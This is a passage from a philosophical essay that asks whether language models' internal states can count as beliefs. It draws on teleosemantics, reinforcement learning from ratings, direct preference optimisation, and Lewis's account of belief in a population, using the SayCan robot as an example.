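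A state could represent the world without being a belief. *Are language models rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) explains the difference by comparing belief with imagination. A man who imagines that he is head chef at a French restaurant makes no mistake if he isn't. If he falsely believes it, he is mistaken, however much the belief helps his confidence in the kitchen. Beliefs are supposed to be true, whereas a pre-trained model's states are only supposed to help it match its training text. If a simplified, false picture of the world predicted the text better, training would favour that picture, and the states that made it up would be functioning correctly.

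When a pre-trained model continues the rutabaga passage, it represents what a believer in sentient rutabagas would say, and it would do as well with a botanist's reply. *Language Models as Agent Models* notes that a model doesn't begin committed to any particular set of beliefs. It resembles an actor who can play both parts, except that the actor also has his own opinion about rutabagas. This makes pre-training alone a poor candidate for the history that belief needs, even if it gives the model states that represent the world.

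### Learning from rewards

Reinforcement learning changes the model's position because the model writes its own answers and those answers have consequences. When people's ratings supply the reward, a well-rated answer makes similar ones more likely. Dretske's girl burnt herself on the stove and learned to pull back whenever a certain inner state occurred. A model might similarly have an inner state that occurs when a question contains a false assumption. If the model gets higher rewards for pointing the assumption out, that state may come to control what it writes because of what the state indicates.

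Training with rewards is the nearest thing in a text-only model's past to a history of acting. Once developers stop changing the model's weights, rewards no longer shape it, and in that respect it resembles an adult who learned by acting and then became paralysed. But the comparison assumes that writing an answer is an action. It also leaves out that the burn mattered to the girl because she was in pain and could have lost the use of her hand, whereas a low reward changes the model without obviously being bad for it.

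Not all training on human preferences has this form. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe direct preference optimisation, which takes pairs of answers that people have compared and makes the model more likely to give the better one and less likely to give the worse one. The answers needn't be the model's own, so the model can learn which answers are better without trying any, as a child might learn from watching her sister touch the stove. This difference matters if belief requires a history of acting, even though the two methods can produce very similar models.

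For teleosemantics, either method may be enough. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine raters who judge answers only by how truthful they are. Training then preserves internal states because they help the model give answers that fit the facts, so those states acquire the function of carrying information about them. A state can have this function even if the model sometimes gets things wrong, just as a diseased heart still has the function of pumping. Hofweber and colleagues further conclude that if training rewards truthfulness, truth becomes part of what the model's states are supposed to achieve, and those states can become beliefs.

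The weak point is that raters can reward only what they think is true. If most of them believe bats are blind, they will give higher marks to an answer that says so, and training will strengthen whatever state produced it. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* argues along these lines that states in pre-trained models represent which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects them towards the beliefs people express in the texts and ratings. Shanahan had also played down the effect of feedback in 2022, writing that a model trained on ratings gives the likely words that users and raters would most approve of.

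Children learn in a similar way, which weakens the objection somewhat. A boy whose parents praise him for saying that bats are blind comes to believe it, and he then has a false belief about bats rather than a true belief about his parents. But his thoughts are also connected with bats in other ways. He inherited a brain that evolved to keep track of animals, and he may see a bat swerve round a branch. A text-only model has only the texts and the ratings, so it is harder to say why its state should count as a mistake about bats when it has done what the training favoured.

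One could answer that the state's function is to be true because the developers asked for truth, but that is how a manufacturer gives a fuel gauge its function, and nobody thinks a fuel gauge has beliefs. A better answer would be a reward that didn't depend on anyone's opinion, such as one for a program that runs or a proof that a computer can check. The model's output would then succeed or fail because of how things are. This could give states about programs and proofs a suitable history, but not states about bats.

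*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) says that models acquire their representations by predicting text rather than through embodied action, social participation or truth-governed inquiry. Training with rewards weakens that contrast by adding people's responses and sometimes a check on whether an answer is true. Some contrast remains, because even a person who had never moved would have had people talking to her for years about things she could see.

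### Which population the model belongs to

On Lewis's account, a paralysed patient's state can count as a belief because of what that kind of state does in the appropriate population, even if it does nothing in her. The same reasoning might apply to a text-only model if it belonged to a population whose members act.

Humanity can't serve as a text-only model's population, because a network's states are physically nothing like ours, so it is never in the state that plays the role of belief in human beings. Lewis allowed Martians to form a population of their own for this reason. But several populations could count as the model's own. Language models in general are too varied a group, since two networks with different weights may have no internal states in common.

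All the copies of a single model are a more promising group. They have identical weights, so exactly the same state can occur in each of them, whereas we can't assume this of two people who believe that a window is open. But if every copy only writes text, the group doesn't help, because no copy is more typical than any other. Whether their states play the role of beliefs still depends on whether writing counts as behaviour.

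The choice matters more if some copies control robots. Shanahan describes SayCan, a system in which a language model trained only on text helps to direct a robot. When a user asks it to deal with a spill, the model scores possible steps, such as finding a sponge, for usefulness, and a separate part of the system uses the robot's sensors to judge which steps are currently possible. Suppose another copy of the same model runs on a computer with no robot. The state that sends the robot for a sponge makes this copy write that someone should find one. The copy without a robot seems to differ from the copy with one roughly as a paralysed woman differs from her healthy sister.

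The problem with this comparison is that it makes the copy's beliefs depend on what engineers do with other machines. If they scrapped every robot tomorrow, nothing inside the copy would change, so it would be strange for the copy to stop believing that sponges soak up water. The robots might also be rare exceptions among millions of copies that only write, and Lewis preferred populations in which the individual's state plays its normal role. He also preferred populations that are natural kinds, and the copies of a commercial product probably aren't one. Nobody has to choose between populations for a paralysed woman, because humanity is our population and hers, and is also a natural kind.
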